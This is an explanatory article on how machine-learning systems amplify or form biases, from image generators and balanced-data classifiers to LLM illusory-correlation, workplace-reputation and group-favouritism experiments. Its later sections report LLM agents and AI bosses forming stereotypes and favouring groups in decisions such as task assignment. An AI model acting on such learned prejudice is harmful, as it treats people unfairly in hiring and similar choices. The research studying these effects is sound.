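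| Training captions compared with the prompts | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| All captions naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| The captions themselves, used as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure understates the model's amplification, because many of those captions stated the person's gender and the model followed them. For captions that didn't, amplification was 2.05 points. Amplification also depends on the wording of the prompt. With "A portrait photo of", 8.7 points remained even after both restrictions on the captions. The researchers also left out occupations that leaned towards one gender in the training pictures and the other in the generated ones. These would have counted against amplification if the average had included them.

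Mismatched captions therefore explain most of the amplification, but probably not all of it. A user who asks for an engineer gets a woman 10% of the time whatever the cause, but the cause affects the remedy, which may be to rewrite the captions rather than change the learning method.

Generators that work without prompts avoid the mismatch. In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained several on photographs of celebrities and clothes, then used a classifier to compare how often attributes appeared in real and generated pictures. Clear-cut attributes changed in frequency by an average of 0.7 points for faces and 1.0 for clothes, while attributes that come in degrees changed by 3.3 and 4.7 points.

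Part of the larger change may come from the classifier. When an attribute comes in degrees, many pictures are close to the classifier's dividing line, so a slight difference in the generated pictures moves many of them across it. Zhang and colleagues' results show that a generator can come close to the proportions in its data. But they measured the size of each change, not its direction, and studied single attributes rather than links between attributes and groups, so they didn't directly test amplification.

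Some of the remaining amplification may come from how people run a trained generator. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. The procedure for removing the noise, called a sampler, has settings that users can change. In experiments on small image sets and Stable Diffusion, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, found that changing these settings could strengthen or weaken an association without any change to the trained model. One setting, guidance, controls how closely the picture follows the prompt. They expected strong guidance to increase bias by favouring typical examples, and extra randomness to reduce it by producing rarer ones.

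Like a classifier's threshold, a language model's temperature setting can exaggerate a preference that the model learned accurately. Temperature controls how strongly the model favours its most probable words. Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 75% and "she" 25%. At a temperature of 1, it uses the words in those proportions. At 0.5, it squares the odds, from 3:1 to 9:1, and writes "he" 90% of the time. At 0, it always writes "he". If the two words were equally probable, they would stay equally probable at any temperature above 0.

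Roos and colleagues also warn that many reports of amplification compare a model with the real world rather than with its training data. The choice of comparison can reverse the result. Wang and Russakovsky had a version of BERT fill in missing pronouns in sentences about occupations, and compared the same answers with three baselines. Amplification was 0.137 compared with an even split between "he" and "she", 0.037 compared with Wikipedia, which is part of the model's training text, and −0.125 compared with American employment statistics.

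This makes it difficult to say whether language models in general exaggerate the associations in their training data. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that they do, and that studies typically find stronger biases in their output than in the training data or the people who wrote it. *Position* (2026) is more cautious and points out that no studies have measured how an imbalance in the data becomes a bias in the model through every stage of training. The cautious view is better supported, since comparing a model with people or employment figures can't separate what the model added from what was already in its data. But *Position* also rejects the idea that a model will simply reproduce its data. Developers can't make women appear in a given share of a model's output just by giving them the same share of the training data, and no known training method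 guarantees that result.

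## Can a network form biases from fully balanced data?

In fully balanced data, the groups are equal in size and the labels are equally common within each group, so there is no association between group and label for a network to amplify. Networks trained on such data can still treat groups differently, but often the only difference is in how accurate they are for each group.

Suppose a hiring program judges 100 people from each of two groups, and half the people in each group are suitable.

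| | Suitable people rejected | Unsuitable people accepted | Accuracy | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 5 | 5 | 90% | 50% |
| Group B, errors in both directions | 15 | 15 | 70% | 50% |
| Group B, errors mostly rejections | 25 | 5 | 70% | 30% |

In both versions, the program makes three times as many mistakes about B as about A. It has a false association of 20 percentage points only in the version where most of its mistakes about B are rejections. Training on balanced data could produce unequal error rates or a false association through coincidences, one group being harder to learn about, the network's starting state, or unlabelled clues.

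### Coincidences

Two unrelated features nearly always show some correlation in a finite sample. With n examples, the chance correlation averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 examples and 0.01 for 10,000. But a network has many features to choose from, and the largest of many chance correlations is much bigger than the typical one. For m unrelated features, a common estimate of the largest is

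√(2 ln m / n).

With 1,000 features, this gives 0.37 for 100 examples and 0.04 for 10,000. These estimates are slightly high, and the typical largest values are nearer 0.33 and 0.034. The estimate grows slowly with the number of features. For 10,000 examples, going from a thousand features to a million raises it only from 0.04 to 0.05.

A network that learns clues specific to each group will therefore pick up more false ones, based on coincidence, about a group with 100 examples than about a group with 10,000. The resulting errors are as likely to favour the smaller group's members as to harm them, but they reliably lower accuracy for that group.

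A coincidence can also produce a false association when the groups are equal in size. Suppose that in 100 photographs, half of men and half of women, being outdoors happens to correlate at 0.33 with the label "confident". If 60% of the men and 40% of the women are outdoors, a program that relies on this clue alone will give men a probability of "confident" about 7 points higher on average, although the label is equally common for both. With 10,000 photographs, a comparable coincidence would produce a gap of about 0.7 points. But if the program must answer yes or no and has no better clue, it will say yes to everyone outdoors, and the gap will be 20 points however weak the coincidence.

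In another sample the coincidence could just as easily favour women. This kind of false association has no consistent direction, and it fades with more data as long as the network has better clues to use. Leino and colleagues studied weak clues that networks weight too heavily, and these fade in the same way.

### When one group is harder to learn about

Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, studied groups that differ in difficulty rather than in size. They first train a separate network on each group and subtract one accuracy from the other. They call this gap d̃. Then they train a single network on both groups and measure the gap again, which gives d. The amplification factor is

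k = d / d̃.

If separate networks are right 95% and 85% of the time, and a shared network is right 94% and 80% of the time, the gap grows from 10 points to 14, so k is 14/10, or 1.4. Bell and Sagun call any k above 1 "difficulty amplification". Subramonian and colleagues made nearly the same comparison in their theory.

Their main experiment used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. A ResNet-18, a common image network with 18 layers, could distinguish flowers from aquatic mammals almost perfectly but was less accurate at distinguishing medium-sized mammals from carnivores. Bell and Sagun combined these two problems into one. Flowers and carnivores shared one label, and aquatic mammals and medium-sized mammals shared the other. Flowers and aquatic mammals made up the easy group, and carnivores and medium-sized mammals made up the hard group. The groups were the same size, and each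 label was equally common in both.

The network learned to classify all the training pictures correctly, but it did so sooner for the easy group. On new pictures, the accuracy gap between the groups peaked after a few steps, shrank a little and then stayed wider than d̃. A shortage of data can't explain this, because the shared network had more training pictures than either separate network.

Across 30 tasks of this kind, k was 1.19 ± 0.12 for ResNet-18 and 0.84 ± 0.04 for LeNet, a much simpler network. If these margins are standard errors, as they seem to be, the evidence that LeNet narrows the gap is stronger than the evidence that ResNet-18 widens it. But LeNet's result is less impressive than it sounds, because the simpler models were inaccurate overall, and a model that learns little about either group cannot show much of a gap between them. For ResNet-18, k was highest early in training,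 at about 1.2, and later settled just above 1. Making the network wider also brought k close to 1.

It is hard to predict which group will be difficult for a network. Bell and Sagun ranked pairs of classes by how well various models could separate them, and the ranking changed from model to model. The distance between two classes' average images explained only about 6% of the variation in how hard they were to separate.

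Bell and Sagun also tested two sets of real photographs. One, FairFace, has 97,698 pictures of faces, each labelled with annotators' guesses about the person's age and race. They selected equal numbers from seven racial groups, with the same mix of ages in each, and trained a ResNet-18 to pick one of nine age brackets. It was less accurate for faces labelled Black than for most other groups, and in five of the six comparisons the gap was wider than predicted from separate training. The gaps between faces labelled white and each other group were always narrower than predicted. Training on about 1.6 times as many faces labelled Black reduced that group's disadvantage, so the groups seem to have needed different numbers of photographs to reach equal accuracy.

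The other set, Dollar Street, has 23,724 photographs of people and everyday objects in 138 classes, taken in households with very different incomes. The program was less accurate for the poorest quarter of households than for most of the others, and training on all the households together consistently widened the gap. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from FairFace because Bell and Sagun had too few pictures to give the four equal-sized income groups the same mix of objects. The program also relied on a network already trained on ImageNet, which underrepresents many parts of the world.

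*Bias-inducing geometries* (Sarao Mannelli, Gerace and colleagues, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. Each of its two groups is a cloud of random points, and a point's label depends on which side of its group's straight boundary it falls. The paper calculates the accuracy on each group of a linear classifier trained on both, in the limit where the numbers of examples and features grow in proportion. The derivation uses a method from physics that is not fully rigorous, but simulations agree with the results.

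The classifier is equally accurate for both groups when they have equal numbers of examples and equally spread-out clouds. If one cloud is wider, accuracy differs even with equal numbers. A group that supplies only 10% of the examples can have the higher accuracy if its cloud is narrow enough. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues compare this to drug trials, where researchers used the greater variability of women's responses as a reason to leave women out. By this calculation, that variability is a reason to include more women than men.

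These results measure only accuracy, so they don't show whether a network also formed a false association about the group it classified least accurately. Whether it does depends on how common each label is. In the earlier painting example, weaker evidence about one group created a false association only because one label was more common than the other. The FairFace data were not fully balanced in this sense, because every racial group had the same mix of ages but the nine age brackets were not equally common. If faces of people in their twenties were the most common, a network would probably guess "twenties" too often for the group whose ages were hardest to classify.

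### Networks that start with a favourite

Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2024) prove in *Initial Guessing Bias* that many untrained networks divide inputs unequally between two classes, even though their weights are random. When the researchers gave photographs of dogs and cats to small untrained networks of one common design, most of the networks labeled nearly every picture a dog or nearly every picture a cat.

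The usual cause is ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Many networks apply it to the intermediate numbers in each layer, which then have positive averages. The next layer multiplies these numbers by random weights and adds up the results to get a score for each class. The positive averages therefore add a fixed amount to each class's score, whatever the input, and this amount differs between classes. The network chooses the class with the highest score, so if one class's fixed amount exceeds the others by enough, the network will choose that class for nearly every input.

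Francazi and colleagues measure the strength of this effect by a ratio, γ. Its numerator is how much a class's average score varies from one random start to another, and its denominator is how much the score varies from one input to another within a single network (both are variances). For very wide networks with two classes, their results imply that the share of inputs assigned to the first class is

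Φ(√γ · u),

where u is a random number drawn once per network from a standard bell curve, and Φ(x) is again the share of that curve below x. If γ is 0, the share is always one half. If γ is 1, every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If γ is 9, about two-thirds of networks assign more than 90% of inputs to one class.

Several common design choices affect γ. One is normalisation, which rescales a layer's numbers to a standard range. Batch normalisation does this across examples, and layer normalisation does it across the numbers computed for a single example. In *Where You Place the Norm Matters*, Francazi, Lucchi and colleagues (2026) found that whether normalisation comes before or after ReLU makes a large difference to γ.

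| Design choice | Effect on the initial preference |
|---|---|
| ReLU | Creates a preference; tanh, a function symmetric about zero, does not if the inputs are centred |
| Max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several numbers | Strengthens it, or creates one |
| Inputs not centred on zero, such as pixel values from 0 to 1 | Strengthens it, or creates one |
| More layers | Strengthens an existing preference |
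| Either normalisation after ReLU | Largely removes it |
| Batch normalisation before ReLU | Leaves a weak preference that doesn't grow with depth |
| Layer normalisation before ReLU | Leaves a preference that grows with depth |

Successful training has to remove most of this preference. If C classes are equally common, then

accuracy ≤ 1 − (largest share − 1/C),

where the largest share is the proportion of inputs assigned to the network's favourite class. With two classes, a network that assigns 95% of inputs to one of them can be right at most 55% of the time. Conversely, a network that is right 90% of the time can't assign more than 60% to either. Francazi and colleagues found that the stronger the initial preference was, the longer training took to remove it.

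How well this works depends on the loss function. Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025), in *Effects of Initialization Biases on Deep Neural Network Training Dynamics*, trained a 50-layer network on photographs in ten classes. Before training, the network gave one class a probability of nearly 1 for almost every picture. Under the standard loss, −log(probability of the correct class), the ten classes' average probabilities evened out within one pass through the data and then rose together. Pellegrino and colleagues also tried a loss designed to cope with wrong labels, which ignores any example whose label the network gives a probability below 0.1. At first it ignored nearly all the examples outside the favoured class, so the network learned little from them. After 20 passes, the network was still perfectly accurate on the favoured class and poor on the other nine.

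A network can classify its training data almost perfectly and still be affected by its starting state. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained networks from random weights of different sizes. With small steps of plain gradient descent, all the networks classified more than 99.5% of the training pictures correctly, but their average accuracy on new pictures ranged from 85% for the smallest initial weights to under 60% for the largest. Training for 5,000 passes hardly changed this. With a standard recipe of larger steps, weight decay and randomly altered pictures, the difference vanished and accuracy was 94%. The result bears only indirectly on initial guessing bias, because Das and colleagues varied the size of the weights, not the preference for a class, but it suggests that ordinary, well-tuned training erases much of a network's starting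 state.

An initial preference for one class creates no association between a group and a label if it affects everyone equally, but it can create a temporary one if the network learns about one group faster. Suppose a network starts by giving everyone a 90% chance of being suitable, when the right figure for both groups is 50%. If it has corrected 80% of the error for group A and half of it for group B, its estimates are 58% and 70%, a gap of 12 points. The gap comes from unfinished learning, as in the delta-rule example, and further training should close it. A random start that favoured the other class would reverse the gap. The risk is greatest when developers stop training early or briefly fine-tune a model that has a new, randomly initialised final layer.

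### Clues that nobody labelled

In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) balanced two sets of photographs, COCO and imSitu (whose labels describe activities), by discarding pictures until each label occurred about equally often with men and with women. They then trained networks to predict the labels but not gender. A second program tried to guess each person's gender from the networks' outputs. For comparison, another program guessed gender from the correct labels, after the researchers added enough random errors to make the labels as inaccurate as the networks' predictions. They call the share of correct guesses leakage, and chance would give 50%.

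| | Leakage from labels with random errors | Leakage from the network | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, all pictures | 60.5% | 70.5% | 9.9 |
| COCO, balanced | 52.9% | 63.2% | 10.4 |
| imSitu, all pictures | 56.5% | 76.9% | 20.5 |
| imSitu, balanced | 53.2% | 74.8% | 21.6 |

Balancing removed most of the information about gender from the labels, but it didn't reduce the amount the networks added. Wang and colleagues suggest that the networks learned from unlabeled things in the pictures. Their example is a set of photographs showing equal numbers of men and women cooking. If children often appear in cooking pictures, a network may use them as a clue to cooking. If children also appear more often with women, the network will then predict cooking too often for women.

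Some invented numbers show how this works. Half of the 100 women and half of the 100 men are cooking:

| | Cooking | Not cooking |
|---|---|---|
| Women with a child | 35 | 25 |
| Women without a child | 15 | 25 |
| Men with a child | 20 | 10 |
| Men without a child | 30 | 40 |

People are cooking in 61% of the pictures with a child (55 of 90) and 41% of those without (45 of 110). A program that uses only this clue gives women an average 53% probability of cooking and men 47%. If it has to answer yes or no, it labels 60% of the women and 30% of the men as cooking. This gap is always in the same direction, unlike one caused by coincidence, and it would stay the same with a million pictures in the same proportions.

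The program could avoid the error by taking gender into account. It would then learn that 35 of the 60 women with a child are cooking, and 15 of the 40 without, which is half of all the women. In this case, hiding gender from the program removes the information it needs to avoid the error.

The leakage figures don't prove that the networks made this error. The second program used the networks' raw scores, which contain more information than yes-or-no labels. Suppose a network gives women scores of 0.9 when they are cooking and 0.1 when they are not, and gives men scores of 0.8 and 0.2. The second program could tell the men from the women by these scores, even though the average is 0.5 for both. A network that is more confident about one gender would show leakage without any false association. A direct test would compare how often the network gives each label to men and to women.

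There is better evidence that photographs contain the necessary clues. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2022), Meister, Zhao and colleagues trained programs to guess gender from altered versions of the pictures in COCO and OpenImages, another large collection. They scored each program by how often it ranked a random picture of one gender above a random picture of the other, so random guessing would score 50%.

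| What the program could see | COCO | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|
| The picture's average red, green and blue | 58.0% | 59.1% |
| The background, with a rectangle hiding the person | 70.8% | 63.0% |

Colour may help because many of the men are on grassy sports fields, while many of the women appear in close-up. Meister and colleagues repeated their tests with people and backgrounds hidden on data with equal numbers of men and women, and got similar results. They also examined a method meant to remove gender from pictures and found that 77% of the information it removed came from the scene rather than the person. Much of that information may be needed to recognise objects, so they consider it largely infeasible to remove every such clue.

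A feature that helps predict gender leads to a false association only if it also helps predict the label, as children did in the cooking example. The colour of the grass may help predict gender, but it won't affect who is labelled "cooking" unless the network also uses it to predict cooking.

### How close real training comes to the ideal

The earlier results on shortcuts implied that a network gains nothing by using a feature unrelated to the label. *NeuronTune* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) derives the same result for a linear model. The weight the model learns for an irrelevant feature contains the factor 2p − 1, where p is the probability that the feature agrees with the label. When p is 1/2, this weight is zero and the model learns exactly the true rule. Hall and colleagues' networks also showed no amplification when group and label were unrelated, though the researchers' measure would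 probably have missed an association that was absent from the data.

The result assumes unlimited data and complete training. Large data sets come fairly close to unlimited data, but balancing can shrink them. To balance COCO, Wang and colleagues had to cut about 22,800 training pictures to about 6,200, which nearly doubles the typical size of a chance correlation. Ordinary image classifiers seem to come close to complete training when the training recipe is well tuned, but a network with an unsuitable loss or a very short training run may not.

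Zheng and colleagues' calculation also assumes that the irrelevant feature is unrelated to the useful ones. This is seldom true of gender in photographs of people, where it is related to the background, the pose and who else is in the picture. Balancing the labels does not change those relationships, and collecting more photographs from the same sources only lets the network learn them more precisely.

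## Do language models form new stereotypes from neutral text they are shown?

Researchers can control every word of a language model's prompt, whereas they can't fully remove the clues in a photograph. They can therefore repeat the 1976 experiment almost exactly, with a language model as the participant.

### Choosing a teammate

Mai and colleagues asked models to pick a creature from one of two groups to join their team for a "Forest Gathering". The models first read 39 statements in random order. In one, a squirrel shared his winter nuts with an elderly turtle, and in another, a monkey threw a stone at a dog. The statements described the same numbers of good and bad acts as in the 1976 study. Nine models each made the choice 100 times, and 99 people recruited online each made it once.

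A second task used 36 statements about two companies. One company had 16 good statements and 8 bad ones, and the other had 8 good and 4 bad, so the proportion of good statements was again the same for both. Participants chose which company's stock to buy.

| | Chose the smaller group of animals | Chose the company with fewer reports |
|---|---|---|
| People | 46% | 40% |
| Average of nine models | 15% | 31% |
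| GPT-4o | 5% | 21% |
| GPT-5 | 13% | 9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 43% |
| Llama 3 8B | 17% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11% | 66% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 32% | 30% |

People's choices of animals did not differ significantly from an even split, and their choices of company barely did. All nine models clearly favoured the larger group of animals, but only six significantly favoured the company with more reports, and Gemma chose the company with fewer reports two-thirds of the time. If the models had responded only to the numbers, the two tasks should have given similar results, so the content of the statements must also have affected their choices.

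Asking the models to think step by step helped a little. On average they then chose the smaller group about 26% of the time and the company with fewer reports about 34% of the time. Mai and colleagues also explicitly told three small models to label every statement, calculate each group's proportion of good ones and ignore the totals. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 then split its choices evenly, but Llama and Gemma still chose the smaller group only about a quarter of the time, perhaps because models of that size count badly.

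### How strong a belief do the choices imply?

Mai and colleagues conclude that models perceive illusory patterns more strongly than people do, but a choice shows only which group the chooser rated higher, not by how much. Under the rule of succession, group A's estimated share of good acts is only 0.012 higher than group B's, yet a chooser who always picks the higher estimate would pick A every time. The models' near-unanimous choices could therefore come from acting consistently on a tiny difference, and people's 46% from acting on the same difference with more noise.

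The paper's control experiments can test this reading. In them, Mai and colleagues changed group A's acts but kept group B's at 9 good and 4 bad. The table gives the share of choices that went to B.

| Group A's acts (good:bad) | 18:8 | 9:4 | 16:8 | 7:6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5% | 37% | 22% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 41% | 31% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | 17% | 52% | 28% | 80% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 32% | 48% | 35% | 61% |

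When the groups were identical in size and rate (9:4), the two GPT models still chose B less than half the time. Part of their preference must come from something other than size or rate, such as the groups' letters or the particular acts.

The last column is evidence against the idea that the models consistently act on a tiny difference. With 7 good acts and 6 bad, A's estimate falls to 0.533, so B leads by 13 percentage points. A chooser who always takes the higher estimate would pick B every time, but the models did so only 61% to 80% of the time. Compared with the case where the groups were identical, this large real difference moved GPT-4o's choices 33 points toward B. Doubling A's acts without changing their proportions moved them 32 points toward A, although the rule of succession then gives A a lead of only 1.2 points. The number of statements influenced the choices far more than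 the rule allows.

In the 16:8 control, 67% of A's acts are good, against 69% of B's. The rule of succession, which assumes a uniform prior, still favours B, by 0.667 to 0.654, yet all four models mostly chose A. Mai and colleagues take this to mean that a larger number of statements can override a better record. They may be right, but choosing A need not be a mistake. A chooser that starts out pessimistic, as though it had already seen two bad acts from each group, would estimate 16/26 for A and 9/15 for B, and so prefer A. A starting belief of one half also favours A if it is given the weight of six or more acts. The prompt's emphasis on limited information also gives a cautious chooser a reason to prefer the group it knows more about.

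Two simple rules fit all four columns fairly well. The first, which Eliot Smith proposed for people, is that impressions follow the number of good acts minus the number of bad ones. By this rule, A leads by 5 in the original, ties with B when the groups are identical, leads by 3 in the 16:8 control and trails by 4 in the last column. The second rule is to estimate each group's share of good acts from a strongly pessimistic prior. If the prior is equivalent to ten extra bad acts per group, A leads by 11 percentage points in the original, ties when the groups are identical, leads by 8 in the 16:8 control and trails by 9 in the last column. With 100 choices per cell, each percentage could be off by almost ten points, so these data are too imprecise to tell which rule fits better.

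The models' written explanations also suggest that they were adding up good acts. In them, the models often treated a larger number of positive statements as a sign of a better group, though an explanation doesn't always describe the calculation that produced the answer.

It's still unclear what share of each group's acts the models believed were good, because nobody asked them. Mai and colleagues also didn't repeat Hamilton and Gifford's second experiment, in which bad acts were more common than good ones. If models shrink their estimates towards one half, or subtract the number of bad acts from the number of good ones, they should prefer B in that experiment, as people did. A strongly pessimistic prior or a preference for the better-known group would lead them to prefer A again.

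Mai and colleagues looked for a cause inside three of the small models using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's internal activity into features that people can try to name. Features for good acts were more than twice as active as those for bad acts. But the text contained 27 good acts and only 12 bad ones, so a model that represented the text accurately could show the same difference. Adjusting the ten features that seemed most relevant raised Llama's choices of B from 17% to 35%. Adjusting ten random features raised them to 29%, so most of the improvement did not depend on finding the right features.

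### Could the models be reciting the experiment?

Psychology textbooks describe Hamilton and Gifford's experiment, so a model that recognised the set-up might repeat the usual human answer without forming any impression of the animals.

Language models often recognise experiments. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 studies that used language models to simulate social behaviour, gave the studies' instructions to six recent models and asked what each study was about. The models identified the purpose in 65% of cases. Older models in a smaller pilot did so in 51%.

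Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested how readily GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 imitate human behaviour described in a prompt. They invented two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that people had chosen 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas, and so on. These choices are not evidence of a preference for Tenits, since anyone who wants more money would make them. Yet the models became more likely to choose a safe payment over a lottery when the payment was in Tenits. With the currencies swapped in the prompt, they leaned towards Tanas.

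In another experiment, the models were shown research reviews about loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. The three reviews estimated that people weigh losses 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07 times as heavily as gains. The models showed more loss aversion in their own choices when the review reported a higher estimate, even though the text described loss aversion as a bias. Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that scientific papers about biases could therefore become self-fulfilling.

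Their models were shown the research, whereas the models choosing a teammate would have had to recall it from training. Recall also doesn't explain some of the teammate results well. Removing two of A's good acts raised GPT-4o's choices of B from 5% to 22%, even though A was still the larger group and most of its acts were still good. A model that had only learned that people think worse of the smaller group should not have changed its answers so much. Recall may have contributed to the preference for A, but the models were evidently also responding to the statements.

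### Reputations in a simulated workplace

A model that works with other models constantly receives new text, much of it written by them. In *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced*, Guo and Xu (2026) simulated a workplace to see whether stereotypes would develop. The workers were agents, copies of a language model that can take actions and send messages. They had numbers instead of names. In each round, the program gave every agent a random task from jobs such as data scientist, manager and janitor, and every agent had an 80% chance of success at every task. The agents saw the results, talked to each other and finally judged which jobs suited whom.

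Within a single run, the agents strongly associated some people with particular jobs, giving those pairings scores between 0.8 and 1.0 on a scale that ends at 1. Averaged over all the runs, the scores were nearly uniform, so agent 3 was no more likely than any other agent to gain a reputation as a janitor. In a comparison experiment, Guo and Xu replaced the numbers with descriptions of people, and the averages were far from uniform. A 28-year-old man with glasses scored 0.52 for data scientist, although his description included nothing about his skills. Those associations came from the models' earlier training, while the numbered agents' reputations formed within the run.

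But the evidence within a run wasn't neutral. If every agent attempts five tasks with an 80% chance of success at each, about a third of the agents will succeed every time and about a quarter will fail at least twice. An agent that thinks better of those that always succeeded has described the sample correctly. Its only mistake is the small-sample problem again, drawing too strong a conclusion about ability from a few results.

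Chance also makes the summary figures hard to interpret. Guo and Xu sorted the jobs into four categories and measured specialisation by

(largest category's share of the score) × ln 4.

The average over all runs was 0.79, which means that the largest category had 57% of the score. If the raters had picked five jobs for an agent at random, the largest category would still contain half of them on average, giving an index of 0.69. With three random jobs, the index would be 0.78. Guo and Xu don't compare their figures with a chance baseline like this. They also report that stereotypes appeared in 99% to 100% of runs, but a language model made that judgement. Since it found stereotypes in nearly every run, it needs to be tested on runs that have none.

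When an AI boss, rather than the random procedure, assigned the tasks, the index rose from about 0.7 to about 0.9, and the agents agreed with each other more. This comparison is more informative because both conditions use the same measure. A boss who keeps giving someone the same kind of work also limits what others can learn about that person, as can happen in hiring.

### A preference that appears only with experience

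Unlike the workplace reputations, the preference reported in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) did not cancel out over many runs. In the paper's game, 24 agents met in random pairs, and each named a letter. Both agents gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent had a record of its last five meetings but no information that it belonged to a larger population. With most of the models tested, the whole population had settled on a single letter by the fifteenth round.

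Populations of agents running the same model favoured some letters over others, although any letter would have worked equally well. This happened even when a single agent with no memories showed no preference. For example, when choosing between Q and M, Llama 3.1 70B agents picked M in 50.8% of 10,000 first moves, which is consistent with chance. By the third meeting they picked M 56.3% of the time, and from then on their success with M made them more likely to choose it again.

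The researchers traced the change to how agents react to their memories. If an agent plays M when its partner plays Q, and in the next meeting plays Q when its partner plays M, it then chooses M 85% of the time. If every Q and M in that history is swapped, it chooses Q only 45% of the time. An agent that treated the letters alike would produce the same percentage in both cases.

Ashery and colleagues describe this as a collective bias that emerges from unbiased individuals. It might be more accurate to say that each agent already had a bias, which couldn't be detected by testing the agent with an empty memory. The group then spread and strengthened it. A developer who tests a model with a single fresh question could miss such a bias.

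Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may know this type of game from their training data and reproduce its usual outcome. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli answer in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that a model can't learn from the research literature which letter should win, and that different models favoured different letters. They also asked the models whether they were playing against one player or a population, and the models always answered one player. This is a good reply on the choice of letter, though something learned in pretraining could still explain why a model reacts differently to Q and M.

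The experiment shows that perfectly symmetrical experiences can bring out an asymmetry in the learner. However, a preferred letter is not a stereotype, because it doesn't link a group to an attribute. Whether the same happens with the names of social groups is unknown, and Ashery and colleagues suggest testing this next.

### Favouritism between arbitrary groups

Studies of this kind often have serious flaws. The PIMMUR audit judged 576 studies by six principles and found that 91% broke at least one. Two of the principles are that the prompt should not dictate how agents behave and that agents should not be able to guess the hypothesis. In one simulation of fake news, 56% of agents ended up believing a false story when prompted to show confirmation bias, compared with 33% without that instruction.

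In another simulation, agents formed friendships and enmities that matched a well-known theory of social balance, and they sometimes named the theory in their reasoning. The share of balanced relationships fell from 61% to 34% when the agents had to work out from conversation who was friends with whom. That change also made the task harder, so the drop may not be entirely due to agents failing to recognize the theory.

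Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, cites the audit as evidence that most reported group effects vanish or reverse under proper controls. That overstates the audit's findings, since it examined the designs of 576 studies but reran only five experiments. None of the five concerned stereotypes, and one, on the growth of social networks, held up.

Chen's own experiments include many of the missing controls. Eight agents belonged to two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold, and divided ten points between a member of their own group and a member of the other. In the usual version of this task, where agents can't keep any points, seeing the group names raised GPT-4.1 mini's favouritism (the points given to its own side minus the points given to the other) by 6.2. When agents could keep points, the names raised it by only 1.8. Among the twelve OpenAI models with a large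 effect in the usual version, the median effect fell similarly, from about 6 points to about 2. Some of the fall is arithmetic, because agents who keep several points have fewer left to divide unequally.

Chen then gave the agents invented histories of ten earlier rounds, in which their own group favoured itself, treated everyone equally or favoured the other group. The table shows the agents' favouritism afterwards, in points.

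| What the agent's own group had done | Favoured itself | Treated both equally | Favoured the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6.4 | 0.8 | −6.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.0 | 1.6 | −5.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

The middle column corresponds to unbiased data, and it shows little or no favouritism. The prompt for the final decision didn't show the group names, which may have kept these figures low. But the agents clearly still had information about who belonged to which group, or the outer columns would be near zero as well. In those columns the agents copied an association that was present in their history. Chen argues that this also shows the agents weren't just reciting what psychologists have found about group loyalty, because then they would not have favoured the other group.

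The three newest models in the table also showed almost no favouritism when they played among themselves without a script. GPT-6 Astra divided the points evenly in 590 of 592 decisions. It split them evenly from the start, so its later decisions followed even splits by the other players. GPT-5.2, the most recent model in the teammate experiment, is about a year old, and nobody has reported how these newer models would choose between the two groups of animals.

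## What happens when a learner's own choices or outputs become its data?

In most of the experiments so far, a researcher decided what the learner would see. But an employer's hiring choices determine what data it gets, because it never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. A program that makes hiring decisions is in the same position, so its early choices limit what it can learn later. Such a learner has to balance exploration, or trying less familiar options to learn about them, against using the best option it already knows.

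### Four equally helpful groups

Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes*, asked whether this balance could produce stereotypes without prejudice, poor memory or unequal group sizes. In their model, a program repeatedly asks a favour of a member of one of four groups, and members of every group help 90% of the time. The program chooses which group to ask using Thompson sampling, a standard method for such problems that dates from 1933.

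The program counts how often each group has helped and refused, and uses these counts to update a uniform prior over the group's rate of help. Before each request, it draws one rate at random from each group's updated distribution and asks the group with the highest draw. A group it has rarely asked has a wide range of plausible rates and sometimes produces the highest draw, so the program keeps exploring.

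The program's estimates follow the rule of succession, so all four groups start at 50%. The table shows how the first few results affect its next choice when it has asked only one group.

| Results with that group | Estimated rate of help | Chance of asking it next |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 25% |
| Helped once | 67% | 40% |
| Helped twice | 75% | 50% |
| Helped nine times | 91% | 77% |
| Refused once | 33% | 10% |
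| Helped once, refused once | 50% | 20% |

Because help is common, the first request usually succeeds, which makes the program more likely to return to the same group. Its estimate for that group rises towards 90%, while its estimates for the others stay closer to 50%. In 50 simulated games of 40 rounds each, the program concentrated on one group and rated it above the rest. When the simulation picked groups at random instead, the estimates were more nearly equal.

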